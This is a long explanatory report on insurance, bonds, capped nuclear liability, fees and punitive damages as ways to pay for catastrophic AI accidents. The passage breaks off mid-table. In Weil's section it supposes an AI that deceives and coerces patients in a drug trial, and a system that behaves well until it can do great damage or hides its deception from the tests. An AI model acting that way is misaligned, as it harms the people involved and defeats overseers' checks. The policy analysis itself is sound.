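With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04) and a 2% chance of the trigger, an investor who doesn't mind risk wants an extra return of 2.1%. This rises to 3.8% at a = 1 and 7.7% at a = 2, so the price of the bond depends on the investors' attitude to risk as well as on the developer's safety.

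In the model, a developer can lower its yield by making good outcomes more likely or by disclosing more, which narrows the range of outcomes that investors consider possible. Disclosure looks very powerful because the model uses a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail. If the trigger starts with a 2% chance, halving the spread of outcomes around the average cuts that chance to about 0.04%. With a power-law tail with an index of 0.7, halving the scale of the losses would cut it only to about 1.2%, so disclosure would still lower the yield, but by far less.

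The model also treats the developer's behaviour as fixed. It shows that investors would charge a developer less if they believed it was safer, but not whether the saving would be large enough to change what the developer does.

### Unclear triggers

Both designs need a contract that defines when AI has caused a catastrophe. The AI Frontiers commentary considers three triggers. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A parametric trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would be fast but might not correspond to any harm. An index of AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but one developer's accident could use up the cover of all five developers.

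The July attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty with parametric triggers. A trigger based on agents breaking into another company's systems might have released the whole principal regardless of the victim's loss, while one based on financial damage might have paid nothing.

The commentary suggests combining the options, so that a technical event would move the principal into escrow and a court would later decide who received it. This protects victims if the developer goes bankrupt, but they may still wait years for compensation. Investors would also have to leave their money in escrow after the bond was due to end. If they wanted 10% a year for the delay, a five-year lawsuit over $500 million would cost $250 million.

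Under the second design, investors are supposed to demand higher yields when a trigger is vague, but they have no reason to do so when it is narrow. A trigger that misses nine accidents in ten cuts investors' expected loss by about 90%, so the developer pays less and most victims receive nothing. A low yield could therefore mean that the system is safe or that the bond covers very little. If the purpose is compensation, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for the trigger rather than leave it to investors.

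### What the developer knows and investors don't

Developers see their own test results and near misses before anyone else, so a developer that believed its chance of an accident had risen could buy more cover at the old price.

A high multiple protects investors from this. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, they make money on average unless the true expected loss is at least five times the assumed 2%. But a high multiple makes adverse selection worse. A careful developer with an expected loss of 0.5% would pay 20 to 28 times that amount, and might go without a bond unless the law required one.

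The main response in both proposals is audits, which would bring each developer's price closer to its own risk. The worry is that developers would choose and pay the auditors, as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. A neutral body could instead assign the auditors and forbid them from selling other services to the developers they audit. Neither measure would help auditors find a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, but in that case the developer would have no private information to exploit.

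### Losses that coincide with a fall in AI shares

An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably make AI shares fall sharply, so investors would lose their principal just as the rest of their portfolio lost value. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on technology shares, so investors would demand a higher spread for an AI bond than for a storm bond with the same expected loss.

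This would not hurt the victims, provided the vehicle held the principal in government bonds rather than AI shares. The problem is the price of the cover and how many investors would provide it.

The AI Frontiers commentary replies that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but that hedge is expensive. To recover $100 of lost principal when AI shares fall by 60%, an investor would have to bet against $167 of shares. If the shares rose by 30% in a year without an accident, the bet would lose $50, several times the $10 to $14 coupon. Options would limit that loss, but they cost money too. The bonds might better suit investors who own few AI shares, which excludes pension funds and others who hold the whole stock market.

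### When investors lose the principal, what deters the developer?

A bond creates the same moral hazard as other insurance. After an accident, the investors lose their principal, while the developer has already paid the coupon and owes nothing more on the bond. This removes much of the developer's incentive to prevent accidents.

The operator's remaining incentive is to lower its coupon by being safer, and under the right conditions this can be a strong incentive. In the earlier example, a $200 million stake gave an operator just enough reason to spend $1 million a year on a precaution that cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose a bond provides the $200 million, an accident uses all of it, and investors charge five times the expected loss. The precaution then lowers the spread from 5% to 2.5%, which saves the operator $5 million a year, five times what it would save by taking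 the precaution with its own money at stake.

But the saving depends on investors seeing the precaution and believing that it works. If the spread falls by m percentage points for each point of expected loss that investors recognise, and they recognise a fraction f of the true reduction, the bond gives at least as much incentive as a stake of the same size when

m × f ≥ 1.

At m = 5, investors need to recognise only a fifth of the improvement. Actual spreads may respond less. Between Class C and Class A of Beazley's bond, the spread falls by about 2.8 points for each point that expected loss falls, and at that rate investors would need to recognise more than a third. The comparison is rough because the two classes cover different layers of the same risk, not operators with different safety standards. If the spread is fixed for three years, a developer that relaxes its precautions in the second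 year also saves money immediately and pays nothing extra until it needs a new bond.

For deliberate misconduct that nobody discovers beforehand, f is zero. A firm that secretly takes a bribe pays the same coupon as an honest one, and if the bribe is discovered later, the investors bear the loss.

The amounts in the AI Frontiers proposal are also small. If five developers split $500 million of cover, lowering the coupon from 14% to 10% would save each of them $4 million a year. According to the commentary, these companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million is unlikely to change their plans. A much larger mandatory bond would give them more reason to improve safety, if enough investors were willing to buy it.

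A regulator could restore the missing deterrent by making the developer bear the first losses. For example, the developer might keep $200 million of its own money in escrow, with a $500 million bond covering losses above that. The escrow would give the developer a reason to prevent accidents, and the bond would add to the victims' compensation. But the developer would still have no extra reason to prevent a $700 million accident from becoming a $7 billion one, unless courts could reach its other assets.

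A bond can also fund prevention directly. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes Cape Lookout Re, a storm bond for a North Carolina insurer. If losses stay low enough, investors pay a spread of 0.35% plus interest into an account that helps policyholders upgrade their roofs. The same 0.35% on a $500 million AI bond would be $1.75 million, which could pay for independent testing of the developers' models.

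## Capped liability for nuclear accidents

A catastrophe bond needs a dollar of principal for every dollar of cover. The owners of American nuclear reactors have instead promised to raise about $15 billion after an accident, without setting that money aside. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country must help pay. In return, the law caps what the industry can owe.

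### Why Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act

When the American government first offered licences for commercial nuclear plants, most utilities refused to build them without affordable insurance, according to Trout. Insurers could provide only $60 million of cover, and an accident might cost far more. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write that Congress wanted to make enough money available for victims and to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of the industry.

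The original Act combined the $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of federal money. The total, $560 million, was also the most that victims could claim. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with payments from the industry. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, private insurance and the owners' commitments together exceeded $560 million, and the federal guarantee for large reactors effectively ended.

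### Insurance first, then retrospective premiums

The owner of each site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the scheme owes an equal share of the rest. This is a retrospective premium, a payment that every member of an industry owes only after one of them has an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts:

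| Source of money | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Subtotal | | $15.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if needed | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Cap on the industry's liability | | $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident costs $3 billion. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $2.5 billion, or $26.3 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims would wait until the following year for the last of the money. After a much larger accident, the owners would take more than six years to pay their full share. To stop early claimants from using up the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money before payments exceed 15% of the fund.

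Putting the $15 billion in escrow would cost the owners $750 million a year at the 5% interest rate used in earlier examples. Their promise to pay costs them nothing until there is an accident, but victims depend on the owners still being able to pay then.

The amounts have changed little since early 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* identifies the scheme's 95th member as a reactor at San Onofre that no longer operates. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors within four years, and each would add $158 million. The cap therefore depends on how many reactors belong to the scheme, not on how much damage an accident could do. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996, so the same premium per reactor would have produced a larger fund then than it does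 now.

### What happens above the cap

The industry owes nothing above the cap. In 1975 Congress committed itself to protecting the public if damages exceeded that amount, and in 1988 it described its goal as "full and prompt compensation" for all claims. It also set up a procedure for preparing compensation plans. But the Act doesn't specify where the extra money would come from, and Congress would have to approve it after the accident, so victims would have no legal right to payment above the cap.

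The NRC can bring new reactors into the scheme until 31 December 2065, because Congress extended the deadline by 40 years in 2024. A reactor already in the scheme stays covered for as long as it operates.

### Strict and channelled liability

Price-Anderson comes close to strict liability after a severe release of radiation, because the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defences.

For smaller releases, liability can still depend on the owner's care. Two sisters sued over their exposure to radioactive material stored at a Missouri site, and a federal appeals court ruled that they could rely on state standards of care even if the companies had followed federal safety rules. Other appeals courts look only to federal standards, so a company that met them has a strong defence, and its liability resembles liability for negligence. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to resolve the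 disagreement. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three appeals courts that look only to federal standards, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five.

Channelled liability directs all claims to one party, here the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims don't have to work out whether to blame the owner, the valve's maker or the engineers who installed it. Channelling also lets insurers put all their capacity into one policy for the site instead of holding some back for claims against each supplier.

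Price-Anderson covers nuclear accidents, so all other American property and liability policies exclude them. But insurers are removing AI from general policies, as described earlier, before anyone has created a comparable fund to replace that cover.

### A stake in other owners' safety

Under retrospective premiums, each owner can lose money through an accident at someone else's reactor. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1-in-20,000 chance a year of an accident that uses up the whole second layer. The chance of such an accident somewhere is then about 0.5% a year, and an owner's expected payment is about $750,000 a year for each reactor. Almost 99% of that is for accidents at other reactors.

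An owner who halved the risk at its own reactor would save only about $4,000 a year in expected premiums. But if a joint inspectorate halved the risk at every reactor, the saving would be about $375,000 per reactor, or $36 million for the whole industry. The premiums therefore give owners little extra incentive to make their own reactors safer, but a much stronger one to fund joint inspections.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice among them, according to Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' mutual insurer for damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join INPO. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief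 operating officer lost their jobs.

It is less clear that retrospective premiums caused this. Congress introduced the premiums in 1975, but the industry founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout himself credits peer pressure, the threat of government action and the industry's shared dependence on public trust. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, which might cost an owner far more than $158 million.

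### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't use, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over local economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

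The insurers paid about $71 million in total. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. Cleaning up the plant cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the liability payments. Much of an owner's financial incentive to prevent an accident therefore comes from potential losses at its own site.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that the first layer can pay quickly after a moderate accident. The retrospective premiums remain untested, because no American accident has ever used up the first layer. From 1957 to 2018, the nuclear insurers paid about $522 million in claims, including legal expenses, which is little more than the coverage in one site's policy today.

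### Fukushima

Damage from a disaster like Fukushima would be many times the American cap. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public alone has passed $90 billion, while Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200 billion. The Service also calculates that an accident at three reactors on one site, as at Fukushima, would have a cap of $47.8 billion, because the owners would owe a separate set of premiums for each reactor.

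| Estimated cost of Fukushima | Share covered by the $16.3 billion cap | Share covered by the $47.8 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | 18% | 53% |
| $170 billion (used earlier) | 10% | 28% |
| $200 billion | 8% | 24% |

Counting three incidents instead of one would be worth $31.5 billion to the victims. Insurers had a similar dispute over how many incidents to count in the attacks on the Twin Towers.

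Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for all the damage from an accident, with no cap, but in 2011 it required financial security of only ¥120 billion per site, then about $1.5 billion. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, could not compensate the accident's victims without help. The government created a public fund to finance the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the fund over several decades. The other operators also lost income, because all of Japan's reactors had stopped running by May 2012. An American accident could likewise shut down other reactors just when their owners had to start paying retrospective premiums.

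Although TEPCO had limited funds, unlimited liability meant that it owed the full amount, its shareholders lost most of their investment, and victims had a legal claim for everything they had lost. Under the American cap, the owners would owe a fixed sum, and victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

Much of western Europe follows the Paris and Brussels conventions, which add public money to the operator's in stages. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes three tiers, in which the operator provides the first €700 million, the country where the plant stands provides the next €500 million, and the member countries jointly provide the last €300 million. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American cap, but the second and third tiers commit governments in advance to paying a stated sum.

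### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure the damage above it. Supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers almost nothing. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, calls the cost minimal in its *Position Statement #54*, and Trout and colleagues state that the scheme has even earned the government modest net revenue. Both sides can be right, because a free guarantee costs nothing until someone uses it, but the company that receives it still avoids paying for insurance.

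The guarantee's annual value per reactor is the yearly chance of an accident whose damage exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average excess. Published estimates differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums insurers charged for the part of the risk they covered to estimate the value at about $22 million per reactor-year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

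Different assumptions about how often reactors melt down can produce a range this wide. Trout describes a 1981 study that found insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was then one in 20,000. Suppose one in ten of these accidents is as bad as Fukushima and costs $170 billion, of which the cap leaves about $154 billion uncovered. The subsidy is then about $770,000 per reactor-year at the official rate and about $38 million at the insurers' rate.

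Trout cites a 1992 review of past accidents that found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, and at the insurers' rate of one in 400 reactor-years there should have been about ten. Either the insurers were too pessimistic or reactors became safer. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. If this figure is for the whole American fleet, it implies about one accident in 19,000 reactor-years, close to the old official estimate.

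The cost of the worst accident is just as uncertain. Several studies report tail indices below 1 for nuclear losses. With a tail that heavy, the average damage above the cap depends mainly on the maximum loss the modeller assumes. Even so, the published estimates of the subsidy are small relative to the value of the electricity. A large reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so the subsidy comes to between 8 cents and $2.75 per megawatt-hour, while the electricity might sell for around $40 per megawatt-hour.

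### Does the cap make owners less careful?

An owner whose reactor does $170 billion of damage owes no more than one whose reactor does $20 billion. Another complaint, reported by the reference publisher EBSCO, is that the Act protects plants even in cases of negligence or misconduct. The cap could greatly reduce an owner's incentive to prevent accidents. Society should be willing to spend up to $8.5 million a year to remove a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a $170 billion accident, but an owner who considers only its own retrospective premium of $158 million has reason to spend only about $8,000 a year.

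Trout replies that owners would be partly judgment-proof even without a cap. A utility worth $10 billion would have reason to spend $500,000 a year to remove the same risk, which is still only 6% of what the precaution is worth. He therefore recommends setting the cap well above what the liable company could pay and requiring insurance up to that amount.

This is a good argument for a high cap, but it doesn't fully describe Price-Anderson. The industry's combined $16.3 billion may be more than any one owner could pay, but a large utility could pay much more than its share. Splitting the bill among 95 reactors protects the owner that caused the accident as well as the other owners.

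The case that insurance made reactors safer rests on how insurers monitor them. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that writes all the liability policies, sends specialised engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge if they find problems. According to Trout, these surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO mostly keeps private. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

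That doesn't prove that the surcharges change how owners behave. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even doubling it would hardly matter to the owner of a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. Inspections and pressure from INPO are more likely to have had an effect, and Trout reports that commentators found INPO very effective. But the NRC inspects the same plants, and there are no uninsured American reactors to compare them with.

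The insurers' own incentive to limit damage also stops at $500 million, their maximum cover, which Trout notes has barely grown since 1957 after inflation. They have good reason to prevent accidents, but no direct financial reason to stop a $1 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion one.

### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout would apply similar rules to the developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would cover only what he calls critical AI occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether they involved weapons of mass destruction or harmed critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for them up to a cap, and would be the only party victims could sue.

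He chooses strict liability because developers impose an exceptional risk on bystanders and can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. Businesses that use a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous. Holding only the developer liable would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more capital to a single policy.

Trout argues for a cap because unlimited cover would be too expensive and because AI may bring benefits that developers don't capture. He also argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. Under the precaution formula from the earlier $10 billion example, a developer with $200 billion at stake and a possible harm of $1 trillion has reason to take any precaution that costs up to 20% of the expected harm it prevents. Trout's claim therefore holds if few useful precautions cost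 more than that. He gives no evidence that few do, and the most powerful models may need expensive precautions.

The developer would also have to carry insurance. Trout expects that without it there would be a winner's curse, in which the companies that most underestimate the danger move fastest and dominate the market. A premium replaces an uncertain future loss with a definite cost today, which even an overconfident founder must consider. A mandate would prevent adverse selection, since careful developers could not go without cover. Insurers that had to pool their capacity would not be competing, so they could fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules without helping a rival.

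The main weakness is the gap between the cap and the available insurance. Trout's later proposal for a mandate requires about $2 billion of cover, which is 1% of a $200 billion cap. For the other 99%, victims would depend on the developer's own assets. The cover would also be much more expensive, relative to its limit, than nuclear insurance. The average nuclear site pays $1.5 million a year for its $500 million policy, or 0.3% of the limit, while insurers quoted Trout 6–10% for frontier AI. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

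Trout's proposal also differs from Price-Anderson by making the AI developer liable. Price-Anderson holds the reactor's owner responsible, not the company that designed the reactor. An AI developer is more like the designer, and the businesses that run its agents are more like the owners. Suppose a chemical company lets an agent control its valves without human approval, and the agent causes an explosion large enough to count as a critical occurrence. Under exclusive liability, the victims could sue the developer but not the chemical company. The developer could refuse to supply customers who take such risks, but to identify them it would need to know what thousands of customers were doing.

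### From reactors to copied software

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics point to the centralised control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons, and the paper responds by comparing AI with civilian power stations instead. But power stations also have physical limits, because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive fuel and the damage spreads outward from a known place. Tran accordingly puts nuclear accidents among the less complex risks, even though their effects can last a long time.

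Even with this limit, the radiation from one plant could make a major city uninhabitable, at a cost far above any existing cap. But a meltdown at one reactor does not cause the same meltdown at the other 93. Copies of an AI model are not separated in this way, and the harm depends on what people have connected them to. An AI system could also help someone cause damage in a country where its developer has no office and US liability law does not bind the courts.

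American reactors are also similar enough for one team of engineers to inspect them all, and they change slowly. Their operators split the cost of an accident across 94 reactors. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, and inspectors would have to assess models that the developers replace every few months.

Even for reactors, rules written for an older technology can fit a new one badly. Price-Anderson's second layer applies to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A plant with four 120-megawatt reactors would have the full $16.3 billion cap. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors from NuScale would generate almost as much electricity, but its total liability would stop at $560 million. The owner would need an insurance policy of at most $74 million, and the federal government would pay the rest of the $560 million. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed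 new licensing rules for very small reactors. The proposal would also amend the Price-Anderson regulations, according to a list from the HPS (2026), a society of radiation-protection specialists.

A threshold for AI models would be harder to maintain, because a newer, smaller model may be able to do what once took a large one. The NRC also knows where every licensed reactor is, and reactors can't be easily copied. Once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can modify it and run it on their own computers. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The law is unsettled on whether the American developer would share responsibility for the chatbot's bad advice. If the developer alone were liable, it would have to insure every modified copy, including those it didn't know about and couldn't switch off.

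## Fees, near-miss damages and public backstops

A developer that owes at most $200 billion has no financial reason to stop a disaster from growing past that amount, and few developers could pay even that much. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the law can charge it for the risk while it is still solvent. Two proposals from 2024 would do this, one through fees and the other through extra damages after smaller accidents. Later proposals would make competitors or the state pay what the responsible developer cannot.

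### Paying for the risk in advance

In the earlier $10 billion example, a precaution cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the operator posts no stake but pays the state a yearly fee equal to the probability of an accident times the harm. The fee is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution saves the operator $50 million a year, equal to the expected harm it prevents, so the operator would take it even at a cost of $40 million a year. A stake would have to be $8 billion to induce the same precaution.

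The operator then weighs its cost of care against the full expected harm, as society would. For a single decision, such as training a larger model, the fee is the change in the probability of harm times the size of the harm. A developer would pay $50 million for a training run that raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

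A fee also discourages activities that do more harm than good. The careful operator with a $200 million stake needed to earn only $2 million a year to keep its agents running, but with the fee it would need to earn more than $51 million.

The weakness of a fee is that it depends on the agency's estimate of the probability of harm. An operator with a stake responds to what it knows about its own risk, but a fee changes only when the agency changes its estimate. The operator therefore saves nothing on the fee by taking a precaution the agency doesn't notice. If the agency's probabilities are ten times too low, the fee for a $10 billion harm gives the operator no more incentive than a $1 billion stake.

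### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout proposes that the state insure developers against uninsurable AI disasters. Any developer training a model above a set amount of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for better algorithms) would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't.

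The fee has to reflect the risk. Trout criticises the old indemnity fees for nuclear plants, which the government set by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Owners could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. The fee he suggests, based on effective compute, could have the same fault, because a developer would save money by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one. The survey would have to cover each developer's models and safeguards as well.

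Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, through quadratic financing, instead of putting them into a fund for victims. The state would top up private contributions to a project until the total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million in total, but if one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive no public money. The rule favours research that several developers want, but it also gives a developer a reason to disguise one contribution as several.

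### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Ordinary surveys give experts little reason to think hard or answer honestly, and the agency cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

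score = log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose an agency asks 100 experts whether a new type of model is dangerous, and everyone starts out thinking the chance is one half. If the models are dangerous, 60% of the experts will have seen a warning sign in their own work. If the models are safe, 20% will have seen one by chance. An expert who has seen a sign now thinks danger is 75% likely and predicts that half of the group will answer yes. An expert who hasn't seen one puts the chance at a third and predicts that a third will answer yes. If all of them answer honestly, the scores are:

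| | Models are dangerous | Models are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share answering yes | 60% | 20% |
| Predicted share for yes | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Predicted share for no | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Score for yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for no | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An expert who saw a sign doesn't know which column applies, but expects an average of 0.11 for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no. An expert who saw nothing expects 0.05 for answering no and −0.28 for answering yes. Both expect to do better by answering honestly, because people who have seen a sign have reason to think that the rest of the group underestimates how common such signs are.

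This holds only if most of the others are honest too. Suppose the models are dangerous. If ten of the 60 experts who saw a sign secretly agree to answer "no", "yes" still scores better than "no". But if 30 of them agree, the score for "yes" falls to −0.35 and the score for "no" rises to +0.22, so experts score better by lying.

Developers have a strong reason to lie in the survey. If a false answer cut a $50 million fee by 1%, the developer would save $500,000, probably more than the survey would pay. Trout suggests much larger payments, or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. The second remedy makes it harder for developers to agree on low estimates, since each gains when its rivals pay more. But that gain also gives each a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks. Trout would also make independent experts most of the respondents, fine collusion and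 reward whistleblowers.

Published surveys can undermine the rule, which depends on experts predicting the group's answers from their private knowledge. Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys shortly before the official one, but researchers already poll AI experts. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Experts who remember such results can predict the group's answers without consulting their own evidence.

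No version of the rule corrects an error that the experts share. If a widely used safety test misses a danger, all 100 experts may honestly answer no, and nobody loses money for being wrong. Engineers' early risk models made large nuclear accidents look about 100 times rarer than they are, so an honest survey based on them would have set the fee at about 1% of the right amount. Trout himself wants more tests of the rule before a government relies on it. The survey is better at collecting what developers know and the agency doesn't than at measuring dangers nobody understands.

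### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil would have courts impose the charge. When an AI system causes an injury that a court can compensate, but could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, and American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

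The formula, from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

S is the punitive award to one victim, and N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's decision. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is all compensable harm the developer should have expected. E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and E_A is the average of that measure over all compensable harms.

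Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and turns to deception and coercion. Suppose one patient suffers a $1 million injury, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. N is then $100 million. If the developer should have expected $5 million of such injuries, all equally relevant to the larger risk, the patient receives

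$100 million × 1/5 × 1 = $20 million

on top of the $1 million in compensation. Five such patients would together receive the full $100 million. If the precautions against an injury did only half as much as average to reduce the larger risk, the award would be $10 million.

The example assumes that a $100 billion loss is uninsurable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. His paper put the limit at $1 trillion, but he would now start lower and raise the limit for a developer that proved it could buy more cover.

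The award also has to account for near misses, in which no one is injured. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that any patient would be injured, the expected compensable harm was $500,000 and each patient's award should be $200 million. The developer would then pay $1 billion in one case out of ten, or $100 million on average. Weil suggests that courts could simply estimate the harm the system actually did. Each award in this example would then stay at $20 million, and the developer's average punitive payment would be only a tenth of the risk.

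### Objections to Weil's proposal

N is hard to prove because it depends on an event that didn't happen. Weil would have evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would. The jury would have to judge the risk as it appeared when the developer deployed the system. Weil accepts that juries will make errors but thinks these matter little if they aren't biased in one direction. Trout expects awards to vary so much that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout's objection is stronger where near misses are rare, because a developer that faces one case in a decade has little chance to learn what courts expect.

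According to AXRP, current law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. The constitutional guarantee of due process limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A limit of nine times would cut the patient's $20 million to $9 million, and the five patients would together receive $45 million for a risk worth $100 million. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

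Some catastrophes may also come without a warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if near misses are unlikely. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case to decide. Developers could also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger, for example by training a system not to deceive patients when it still deceives everyone else. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and wants the damages formula to put heavy weight on how closely each injury is linked to the larger risk. That weighting helps a court compare injuries, but the court can't award damages when no injury occurs. A developer pays a fee whether or not anything goes wrong.

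### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe it causes, all the other frontier developers must cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on US state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed member. Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $80 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, and its competitors split the other $60 billion according to how risky each one is. If four competitors have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

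Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools that they would otherwise keep to themselves or never build. Friedman expects them to negotiate common safety rules and set up mutual insurers, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. Because there would be only a few members, each would pay a much larger share of the cost of a rival's accident than a reactor owner does under the Price-Anderson Act, and so would have more reason to intervene. But AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, which makes inspection harder.

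The scheme need not weaken the incentives of the developer responsible for the harm, because that developer still loses everything before its competitors pay. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could push its staff and technology towards less careful companies. He therefore considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

The risk shares are a weaker part of the design. Friedman suggests calculating them from computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. These measure a developer's size better than its safety, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. The competitors' money may also be unavailable when victims need it, since a disaster that bankrupts one developer would probably reduce the value of the others.

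### Four layers of cover

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, combines private and public money in three tiers: compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest disasters. His pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, while Friedman's would pay only when the damage exceeds what one developer can pay. Pooling handles small, frequent losses well, but an industry that shared only those would have no stake in its members' worst accidents.

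Developers would keep more of the risk if they put up a stake below the insurers' layer and shared an industry layer above it. Suppose five developers each put $200 million in escrow, the deterrence stake from the $10 billion example. Insurers cover the next $400 million. *The coverage gap* reports that this is the lower end of what Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb from a single company's loss. The five developers then cover the next $15 billion, up to $3 billion each, and the state pays for damage between $15.6 billion and $200 billion.

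| Who pays | $50 million loss | $5 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer's stake | $50 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Insurers | nothing | $400 million | $400 million |
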